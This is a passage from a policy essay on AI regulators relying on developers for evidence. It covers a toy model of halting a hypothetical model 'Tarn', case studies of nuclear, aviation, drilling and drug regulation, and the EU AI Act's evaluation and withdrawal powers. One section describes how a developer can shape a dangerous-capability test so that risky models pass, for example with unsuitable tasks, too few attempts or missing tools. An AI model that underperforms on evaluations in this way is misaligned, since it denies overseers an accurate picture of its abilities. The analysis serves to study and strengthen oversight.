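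Wagner argues that companies can dominate a decision while officials actively resist them, and that companies may do so without intending to. The theory does not require officials to be corrupt or even sympathetic to the companies, which distinguishes it from the accounts that Engstrom (2013) contrasts. In classic capture, small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, officials gradually come to think as the industry does.

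In a preliminary study, Wagner and two colleagues counted recorded contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency before it proposed rules on hazardous air pollutants. On average, industry had 153 contacts per rule, state and local regulators had 9, and public interest groups had 0.7. Agencies seek out companies partly for fear of losing in court, because the firm that knows most about a technology can also build the best case against a rule. An AI regulator faces a similar risk if it issues an order without knowing the facts that the developer will present to a judge.

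Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation to guard against capture. Wagner's figures suggest that these groups would also need money and technical staff.

Wagner limits her argument to technical rules that escape public attention. An order against a famous AI model would attract attention, and rivals, journalists and researchers would soon help officials find the important evidence, but they could do little on the first evening. If officials asked Tarn's developer on Friday for everything relevant and it sent a million pages of logs, the officials would probably still not understand the evidence by Saturday.

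### A toy example

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a regulator's decision. Five in every hundred models are dangerous, and a dangerous model that stays on the market does harm of 100. Halting any model, dangerous or not, does harm of 10 because people lose a useful service. Halting therefore reduces expected harm only when the chance of danger is above 10%, since 10% of 100 is 10.

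If the regulator has only developers' assurances to go on, every developer will call its model safe. The regulator will still put the chance of danger at 5%, so it never halts a model and expects a loss of 5 per model.

If the regulator has an independent test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, then out of 1,000 models, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%, so halting it is worthwhile. Each of the 135 halts adds 10 to the regulator's losses, and each of the 10 dangerous models that the test misses adds 100, for a total of 2,350, or 2.35 per model.

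In the final case, the developer shapes the test. It might choose tasks that do not suit the model, allow too few attempts or leave out useful tools, and every result it reports could still be true. The test now catches only 20% of dangerous models and still flags 10% of safe ones. Of the 105 models it flags, 10 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous. That is just under the 10% at which the regulator would act, so it never uses its power.

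| What the regulator has | Chance of danger after an alarm | Best decision | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's assurance only | No alarms; always 5% | Never halt | 5 |
| Independent test | About 30% | Halt after an alarm | 2.35 |
| Test shaped by the developer | 9.5% | Never halt | 5 |

A regulator that mistakes the shaped test for the independent one does slightly worse than a regulator with no test. It halts 105 models, 95 of them safe, and leaves 40 dangerous ones running, for a loss of 5.05 per model. It also believes a model that passes has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is about 4.5%.

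The false-alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate. If a test flagged 20% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, a flagged model would have a 34% chance of being dangerous, enough to justify a halt. The regulator would still miss most dangerous models, but it could defend the halts it ordered.

The regulator needs that defence most the first time it issues an order. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency with great powers it rarely uses is vulnerable to defeat when it first tries them. Even with the good test, about 70% of alarms come from safe models, so the first order would probably turn out to be a mistake. If a second test, with errors unrelated to the first test's, also raised an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous would rise to 77%, but running a second test takes time that an emergency may not allow.

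### Making developers careful

In the example so far, chance has determined whether each model is dangerous or safe. In practice, developers can influence this. Suppose precautions cost a developer 10 and make its model safe, a model without them is dangerous, and a halt costs the developer 20.

If the regulator halts a model whenever the independent test raises an alarm, a careless developer faces an 80% chance of a halt and a careful one faces 10%. A halt costs the developer 20, so being careful reduces its expected loss by 20 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14. Precautions cost 10, so the threat of a halt gives the developer a reason to be careful. If the regulator never halts a model, or halts every model, being careful saves nothing.

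With the shaped test, taking precautions saves the developer only 20 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 2, even if the regulator acts on every alarm. For precautions to be worthwhile, the developer's loss from a halt would have to exceed 100 instead of 20. Legislators could try to raise it that far with large fines, but officials who already think an alarm is too weak to justify a halt are unlikely to act on it just because the penalty is five times harsher.

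Developers can also gain by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company may rationally put off complying while it negotiates, even when complying would cost less than the eventual penalty. Waiting postpones the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose increasing the pressure the longer a company resists. This is harder for a regulator that depends on the company for its evidence, because it has to keep negotiating to learn whether the company is resisting or needs more time.

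### When every developer is careful

Even with the independent test, the regulator has a commitment problem. It wants developers to believe that it will act on alarms, but when the time comes it has reason not to. If the threat of a halt makes every developer careful, no model is dangerous and every alarm is false. A regulator that is free to choose would then ignore an alarm, since a halt would mean a loss of 10 and prevent no harm. Developers can foresee this, so they stop taking precautions. Alarms then become meaningful again, and the regulator has reason to act.

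In theory, the regulator and developers settle at a point where neither gains by changing course. With these numbers, about 1.4% of developers skip precautions, which makes the chance of danger after an alarm exactly 10%. The regulator acts on about 71% of alarms, so a developer does equally well whether it takes precautions or skips them. A developer that cannot predict whether it will meet a bold official or a hesitant one faces much the same odds, even though officials would not decide at random.

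The regulator's expected loss is then about 1.4 per model. If it could bind itself to act on every alarm, all developers would be careful and the loss would fall to 1, entirely from halting safe models. So the commitment problem weakens a well-informed regulator but does not make it powerless. Binding itself would not help a regulator with the shaped test, because precautions would still not be worthwhile for developers even if it acted on every alarm.

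Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army that burns the bridges behind it to show that it will not retreat, but they acknowledge that it makes regulation less flexible and more adversarial. An AI regulator could commit itself in a similar way by publishing in advance the test results that would trigger an order to halt a model. It could also build a reputation by acting on alarms that it suspects are false, so that developers take later ones seriously. But if later testing shows that most of the halted models were safe, courts and politicians may make the next order harder to issue.

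### Would an ignorant regulator be more frightening?

Developers might fear a regulator more when they cannot predict it, and officials who understand little about AI are hard to predict. A company that could lose its main product because of a misunderstanding has good reason to be cautious. Ayres and Braithwaite offer some support for this, arguing that even a large company with good lawyers struggles to work out which of many penalties an agency would really use, which gives the agency room to bluff. They also describe Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors. Fines were tiny, so the inspectors talked instead about the humiliation of a court appearance and bad publicity.

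Fear of a halt does not make developers take precautions if the regulator is as likely to halt a safe model as a dangerous one. A developer would then do better to spend its money on lobbying, lawyers or avoiding the regulator's attention. It might also withhold information that an uninformed official could misread, which would leave the regulator knowing even less.

A bluff can still work if developers are unsure how much the regulator knows. In the toy example, precautions are worthwhile for the developer as long as it thinks there is at least a 72% chance that the regulator has the independent test and will act on it. But a regulator that gets its information from the developer will struggle to bluff, because the developer knows what it has told the regulator and what it has left out. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves doubt that an agency could keep up a bluff for long in a more litigious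 country such as the United States.

Ignorance may be less of a problem than the example suggests if frontier AI is far more dangerous than it assumes. If a dangerous model did harm of 500 instead of 100, halting a model would be justified above a 2% chance of danger. An ignorant regulator should then halt every model, at a loss of 10 each, because the expected loss from leaving them running would be 25 each. This is a serious argument for caution under ignorance, but the independent test would still help. The regulator could let the models that passed stay on the market, which would reduce its loss to 6.35 per model. The test would also give developers a reason to make their models safe, which halting everything does not.

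### What developers need from regulators

Developers also depend on regulators. A developer that wants to sell in the EU needs the Commission to leave its model on the market, and cautious customers may want to hear from an official body that a model is safe. A regulator could use this dependence to reduce its own, by refusing market access to any developer that does not let outsiders examine its model, which in Milgrom's terms would penalize silence.

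Companies also care about more than money. Executives interviewed by Brent Fisse and Braithwaite after public scandals at their companies cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though few of the companies had suffered much financial damage. Ayres and Braithwaite add that nursing homes often agree to costly improvements where inspectors never prosecute, because the law requires the improvements or because managers agree that residents will benefit. Treating such people as cheats can destroy their goodwill. Some AI developers would presumably take precautions without any threat, and a regulator can safely rely on what they report. But they are hard to tell apart from the others, and a developer's own account is weak evidence of its honesty.

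Official approval also loses its value if the regulator approves everything. In the toy example, a model that passes the independent test has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5% before testing, so customers have good reason to want that approval. The chance is still about 4.5% for a model that passes the shaped test. Customers who knew this would place little value on the regulator's approval, but others might still value it highly, and developers could then profit from the regulator's reputation until something went wrong.

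Market access gives a regulator less leverage as its country comes to depend on a model. If hospitals, banks and the government use Tarn every day, the harm to society from a halt might rise from 10 to 40. The chance of danger would then have to exceed 40% to justify a halt, and the 30% chance that follows an alarm from the independent test would no longer be enough. Tarn's developer would know this, and could make a halt more harmful by signing up more hospitals.

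## What happened in other industries when regulators relied on the firms they oversaw?

Regulators in older industries have long dealt with companies that can make a halt expensive and also know most of the relevant facts. In autumn 2001, for example, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio told its regulator that shutting down early might leave the region short of electricity that winter. Four American cases show what can happen: Davis-Besse in 2001–2002, the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018–2019, the halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and the drug thalidomide in 1960–1962. Officials had the legal power to stop something dangerous in all four, but they got their technical knowledge from different sources.

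People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they can show how reliance on a company ends badly but not how often. Hardly anyone has heard of the other decisions that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made by the process it used at Davis-Besse. The NRC said it made about 1,500 such licensing decisions a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress.

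### Davis-Besse: a shutdown order that stayed in draft

The Davis-Besse reactor sits in a steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid to guide the rods that control the reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction but can corrode the lid if the water leaks. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure could blow the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape.

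On 3 August 2001, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March, when the reactor would stop for refuelling anyway. By mid-November, it was the only one of the 12 highest-risk plants that had not settled on a date the NRC would accept.

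The NRC could order a shutdown if it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe, without proving that anything was broken. It had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, according to GAO. That was in 1987, after the NRC discovered control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

NRC officials had strong indirect evidence that nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), by the agency's Inspector General, reports that the six other reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracks. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, and the plant's licence required a shutdown within 30 hours if even one leaked. But nobody had seen a leak, and many NRC staff told the Inspector General that they would not act against a plant without absolute proof. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC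 could get that proof only by shutting the plant down.

The staff nevertheless drafted an order. The agency's lawyers raised no objection, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November. Six days later, a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. The company had sent a list by that afternoon. The next day it formally offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign a control room operator to respond to an accident. One NRC official later described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". After accepting the offer, the NRC learned that the operator would have other duties.

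Between 12 and 16 staff met on 28 November to decide whether to go ahead with the order, and three voted to do so. The manager in charge then called a second vote on whether anyone expected a nozzle to blow out, or another serious accident, before 16 February. Nobody did, and the agency dropped the order. It kept no minutes and no list of who attended. The second question was narrower than the first, and different from it, because someone who knows little about a reactor may have no particular reason to expect an accident in the next few weeks and still lack reasonable assurance that it is safe.

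The NRC also estimated the yearly chance of a nozzle accident at about 1 in 50, relying partly on information from FirstEnergy. It multiplied this by FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370, to get an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. Under the guidance the staff were using, the NRC would normally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and disputed that they had used this number. GAO found no record to support them. GAO's consultants made the more basic objection that the calculation ignored corrosion.

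Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, roughly as the NRC had predicted. While repairing one of them in March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's lid. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold the pressure. It wasn't designed for that and had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

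### What FirstEnergy had told the NRC

FirstEnergy had argued that its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 made it safe to wait. The appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Geisen* (2010) describes gaps in those inspections. The engineer in charge in 1996 estimated that he had seen 50% or 60% of the lid. In 2000, thick boric acid deposits kept the crew from getting a camera through five of the 18 inspection holes. In the first draft of the company's reply to the NRC, an engineer wrote that FirstEnergy had inspected 95% of the nozzles. When a colleague questioned this, he changed the figure to "majority", and when someone asked what that meant, he answered 90%.

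In its acceptance letter, the NRC said it had based its decision on FirstEnergy's letters and on experience at other plants. In January 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. By then, the NRC said it would never have allowed the delay had it known the state of the lid, as the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reported. An appeals court later upheld the conviction of David Geisen, a FirstEnergy engineering manager, for concealing facts and making false statements.

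The Justice Department said the penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by delaying the inspection. A penalty of that size is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company gains $28 million by misleading a regulator and has an even chance of having to pay it back, it comes out $14 million ahead on average. Prosecuting individual employees probably frightened other operators more. The hole in the lid also made an investigation hard to avoid. A company that exaggerates how thoroughly it has tested an AI model may leave no evidence as obvious as that.

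The Inspector General also blamed the NRC, finding that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven much of its decision. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003), the commission's chairman, rejected this finding. He argued that the staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern, that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks, and that it was unfair to judge them by corrosion nobody knew about. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to settle the question of motive.

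Meserve was right about the cracks. But he also wrote that FirstEnergy's information, together with the staff's own analysis, justified the delay, and the later prosecutions undermined that defence. The NRC had asked about one hazard and judged it well, but an accurate account of the deposits on the lid might have alerted it to the other.

The NRC had leverage. FirstEnergy offered concessions within hours of hearing about the order, and its president told the Inspector General that if NRC staff had remained unconvinced, a telephone call would have been enough for him to shut the plant by 31 December. The threat was credible in the sense used earlier, because the company believed the NRC would act on bad news. That belief also gave the company a reason to keep bad news to itself.

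The NRC had its own resident inspectors at the plant, but their access helped little because nobody had told them what corrosion looks like. GAO found that they knew about boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not understand what these signs meant and did not fully report them. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections.

### Boeing 737 MAX: checking by the company's own employees

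The NRC employed its own inspectors at Davis-Besse, but in aviation the regulator lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the design of a new type of aircraft meets its safety rules before any airline can fly it in the United States. Certification takes thousands of separate findings about parts such as wiring, software and brakes. US law allows the FAA to delegate many of these findings to qualified engineers whom the manufacturer pays and manages. The FAA chooses which findings to keep for itself and oversees the rest.

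The FAA has good reason to delegate this work. It could never employ specialists in every part of an airliner, and flying became much safer during the decades when it did so. But to decide which parts to examine itself, the agency has to know which are new or dangerous, and it learns this largely from the manufacturer.

The dangerous part of the 737 MAX was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about that change. Pilots' manuals in the United States did not explain the software.

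Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee examined a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, with a result he considered catastrophic. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted that its Republicans called it "partisan". Boeing's admissions in the 2021 settlement do not depend on the committee's judgement.

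The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to regain control if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but the directive did not mention MCAS.

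### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

In early December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Transportation Committee, made the analysis public at a hearing a year later. He pointed out that it assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

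The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The decision had some logic. The estimated number of crashes covered several decades and a future fleet of thousands, and airlines had received only a few hundred of the aircraft by then. The expected number of crashes in the few months before the fix would therefore have been well below one. An official who trusted the estimate could conclude that a reminder to pilots would be enough until then.

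But the estimate was only as reliable as its assumption about pilots. If the FAA had assumed that 10 crews in 100 would fail to respond in time, the same method would have given roughly ten times as many crashes. The FAA had produced its own number, so in one sense it had an independent evaluation, but it still relied on the kind of optimistic assumption about pilots that had misled Boeing, even though the Lion Air crew had tried to counter the software for several minutes and crashed.

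### China, Europe, then the United States

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. China's aviation authority grounded the country's 737 MAX aircraft on 11 March, citing similarities with an earlier crash that also involved a new 737 MAX shortly after take-off. The European Union's aviation agency followed on 12 March. That day, Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration, said the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and the United States did so that afternoon.

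The FAA knew the aircraft best and was the last of these authorities to ground it. Elwell wanted data linking the two crashes first. China and Europe grounded it because a new model had crashed twice within five months, and asked for the explanation afterwards. The FAA changed its mind because of evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which showed that the two flights had moved in a similar way. The tracking data came from an outside company, so neither Boeing nor the FAA had to vouch for it.

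China and Europe turned out to be right, but they acted before the cause was known. If investigators had found a bomb or an engine fire, the groundings would have looked hasty. Trade tensions with the United States may also have made the decision easier for China. Even so, regulators with less technical knowledge acted sooner because they accepted a lower standard of evidence. The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months, until November 2020, so Elwell had good reason to see a grounding as expensive, but the two crashes had killed 346 people.

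### The Gulf of Mexico: a halt that a court blocked

Officials who act quickly on thin evidence may have to defend their decisions in court. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The Interior Department had the power to suspend drilling for safety reasons, but it knew less about deepwater wells than the companies drilling them. The national commission that investigated the spill found that the department's drilling regulator lacked the money, training and petroleum engineering experience it needed.

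President Obama gave the department 30 days to report on how to make drilling safer. Staff consulted outside engineers, several of them chosen by the National Academy of Engineering, and sent the report to the President on 27 May. The next day, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped work on 33 wells.

The report's summary stated that seven of the Academy's experts had reviewed its recommendations, but the draft they reviewed did not contain the six-month halt as published. Eight of the experts consulted, five of them from the Academy's group, publicly disagreed with a blanket halt. Some thought that stopping work partway through a well could be dangerous. The department apologised to the experts. Its Inspector General later traced the misleading wording to a late edit by White House staff, and the officials interviewed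 denied intending to deceive anyone.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply boats for the rigs, sued along with other service companies. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the halt on 22 June. He called the statement about the experts misleading. His broader objection was that the report described what had gone wrong on one rig without explaining why the government should treat all 33 wells as dangerous or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. He held that the companies would probably succeed in showing that the order was arbitrary.

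One could reasonably reply to the judge that in June 2010 nobody knew exactly why the well had blown out, so nobody could say which other wells shared the fault. Until investigators find the cause, a broad halt may be the only way to cover every well that has it. The NRC had used similar reasoning about Davis-Besse, but with much better evidence, because all six comparable reactors had turned out to be cracked. Salazar had one failed well as evidence, and a report that did not make this argument.

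The government lost less than the ruling suggests. Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a new one on 12 July, with a longer explanation and limits based on the type of drilling equipment. Companies had little reason to restart expensive work in the three weeks between the ruling and the new order. The department lifted the second halt on 12 October, before any court had overturned it. An appeal court later threw out a finding that the department had been in contempt of Judge Feldman's ruling. The government saved the policy by giving better reasons for it, but it could have given them in May. Its false claim of expert support had also given the policy's opponents their best argument.

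### Thalidomide: a refusal without a laboratory

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. The drug was already on sale in West Germany, Britain and other countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before.

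Kelsey did not test the drug herself. A 1938 law required the applicant to submit adequate tests showing that the drug was safe, and it allowed the FDA to refuse an application that fell short. Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a second pharmacologist, read what Merrell sent and judged it inadequate. The animal studies were thin, and many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than results. Merrell supplied the information, as FirstEnergy and Boeing did, but gaps in that information kept the drug off the market.

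The law let Merrell start selling thalidomide if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Each time the deadline came near, Kelsey declared the application incomplete and asked for more information, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell's representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors about 50 times. In February 1961, she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She asked Merrell about it, and then asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have.

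In November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with severely deformed limbs, and the drug's German manufacturer withdrew it. In March 1962, Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States. By the usual estimate, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and the FDA counted 17 American children among them.

Thalidomide reached American patients partly because the law controlled sales but left trials almost unsupervised. Merrell did not need the FDA's permission to send more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called investigational use. Many of the doctors kept poor records or none, so officials struggled in 1962 to find out who had taken the tablets. AI companies have a similar freedom where the law covers only models on the market.

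Kelsey also benefited from time and from harm to patients in other countries. She insisted on evidence long enough for doctors in Germany and Australia, where thalidomide was on sale, to discover that it deformed babies. If every country had waited as she did, nobody would have learned of the danger that way, and the world would have depended on better animal tests to reveal it.

In October 1962, Congress abolished automatic approval, so no new drug could be sold until the FDA approved it, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Some proposals for AI would shift the burden of proof to developers in a similar way. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, without a matching gain in quality. Other researchers have attributed part of that fall to other causes, but a regulator that demands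 proof will certainly keep some useful products from people who need them. Delay does far more harm when a drug treats an otherwise fatal disease than it did with thalidomide, because patients had other sedatives.

### Reactors, aircraft and drugs compared with AI models

FirstEnergy's claim that it had inspected 90% of the nozzles is the clearest parallel with AI. When a developer reports finding no dangerous ability in a model, the value of that report also depends on how much the testers looked at. FirstEnergy had video of the cleaning in 2000, and a consultant who watched it while preparing for the next shutdown saw thick deposits near the top of the lid. The NRC might have learned the same from the tapes, but it was arguing with the company over letters and poor photographs. California and New York are in a similar position when they receive summaries of developers' risk assessments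 without the test data.

Older industries have much that an AI regulator lacks, although AI is easier to examine in one respect.

| | Standard that officials could apply | Evidence from elsewhere | Can officials examine it while it is in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | No leakage allowed through the vessel or its nozzles | Inspections of six similar reactors | No, the reactor must shut down |
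| Aircraft | Detailed design rules | Flight data and wreckage from two crashes | Partly, in simulators |
| Deepwater wells | Equipment and drilling rules | One blowout, with its cause still unknown | Partly, by inspecting the rig |
| New drugs | Adequate tests of safety | Reports from doctors abroad | Yes, by following patients |
| Frontier models | Few agreed limits | A small number of incidents | Yes, by testing a copy |

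The NRC could see that its estimate exceeded an official limit, although it went ahead anyway. No regulator has an accepted limit on how often a frontier model may help someone break into a hospital's computers. The FAA could estimate future crashes because it had decades of records of aircraft and crew failures. Frontier models have caused too few recorded disasters to support such a calculation, and each new model may have abilities its predecessors lacked. An AI regulator's estimate would therefore depend even more on guesses like the one about 99 crews in 100.

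An AI regulator, however, can avoid the NRC's Catch-22 because it doesn't have to halt a model to learn about it. Nobody could inspect the lid at Davis-Besse without stopping the reactor, but evaluators can test one copy of Tarn while other copies keep serving customers. The regulator still needs a copy from the developer and some days to test it.

*Hornbeck* shows the risk of making an order too broad. Suppose officials halted Tarn and three rival models because the rivals might share its weakness. A judge who followed Feldman's reasoning would ask what evidence the officials had about each rival. They could answer by running the same jailbreak on those models, which might take an afternoon if the models were on public sale. As in the Gulf, a business that merely depends on the product could bring the challenge, and one of Anthropic's customers has already sued over the June 2026 order.

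Other countries' experience would help an AI regulator less than it helped Kelsey or the FAA. Thalidomide had been on sale in West Germany for almost three years when Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, and the drug had the same chemical formula in both countries. An AI developer can release a model in most of the world on the same day, change its safeguards overnight, and replace it a few months later. A foreign regulator's findings might therefore describe a product that nobody uses three months later.

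## Can the European Commission judge a model before it restricts it?

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and then test the model, using its own staff or experts it appoints, so it does not have to rely on other countries' findings. But the Act does not expressly require it to do either before it asks a developer to take a model off the market. By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

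### From an alert to an evaluation

The procedure can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Commission. Article 90 of the Act allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*. An alert needs a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After informing the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, the Commission may then use its powers but does not have to.

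The Commission had planned to rely heavily on these alerts. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that alerts would help the Commission monitor models during that year. But the Commission didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for the first ten months there was no panel to send alerts.

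Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if at least a third of the panel's members agree. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under such a rule, FirstEnergy would have risked a fine for telling the NRC that it had inspected 90% of the nozzles at Davis-Besse, but only once someone discovered that the figure was false.

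The Commission can find out for itself by evaluating a model under *Article 92*, which gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel, without first requesting information. If the Friday email about Tarn reached the AI Office and Tarn counted as a model with systemic risk, the office could go straight to testing.

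The office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, but it doesn't need the Board's consent. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet next in early March. In an emergency, the office would therefore have to consult the Board's members between regular meetings.

### Restriction without an evaluation

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". In the text on the AI Act Service Desk, only one requires a prior evaluation. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

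| Legal basis | What the Commission can do | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Nothing, though it may hold a dialogue with the developer |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model for compliance | Insufficient information under Article 91; consulting the AI Board |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model for systemic risk | Consulting the AI Board |
| Article 93(1)(a) | Request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and EU representatives | No evaluation |
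| Article 93(1)(b) | Request safeguards against a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No evaluation expressly |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply |

The harshest measure is therefore subject to a less demanding condition than a milder one. The drafters seem to have intended this, because an introductory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also mentions "identified systemic risks" only in connection with safeguards. This makes some sense, since a model may have to leave the market for reasons that no test would reveal, such as a developer outside the EU refusing to appoint the European representative that Article 54 requires.

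But the wording also covers withdrawing a model because it is dangerous. A developer that challenged the withdrawal in court would ask why it was necessary and appropriate, and the Commission would struggle to answer without test results. The US Interior Department had the legal power to halt drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, but a judge blocked its first order because the department had not explained why all the wells covered by the order were dangerous.

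Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a developer but not order them. It can fine a developer that refuses a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million. If the company expected to earn more than that by keeping its model on the EU market, the fine alone would not persuade it to comply, although refusing would also risk further proceedings and damage to its reputation with European customers.

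The developer can also negotiate. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer safeguards. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. FirstEnergy avoided an early shutdown with a similar offer, which the NRC accepted without knowing the condition of the reactor's lid. The EU rules give some protection against that mistake. If the Commission has opened and then closed a case, it can reopen the case when the developer breaks its commitments. It can also do so when the closing decision rested on misleading information, although it would first have to find out that the information was misleading.

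### Access as deep as an employee's

Article 92 gives little detail on what evaluators may see, beyond access through an application programming interface (API, a channel through which software sends requests to a model) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission added the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). An implementing regulation sets out how to apply a law the EU's legislators have already passed. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

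Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model, which could help them work out why it gave an answer. Access can include every level that the developer gives its own employees. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer might argue that a test of Tarn's refusals does not require its weights.

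The Commission can also set minimum technical standards for the access, including speed and capacity, which can determine whether a test finishes in time. Suppose evaluators want to give Tarn 500 hacking tasks and run each one 20 times, with each run lasting ten minutes. The test would take about two weeks if the developer allowed five runs at once, but a little over eight hours if it allowed 200. The regulation separately forbids constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, so a developer could not lawfully use a slow connection to hold up the test.

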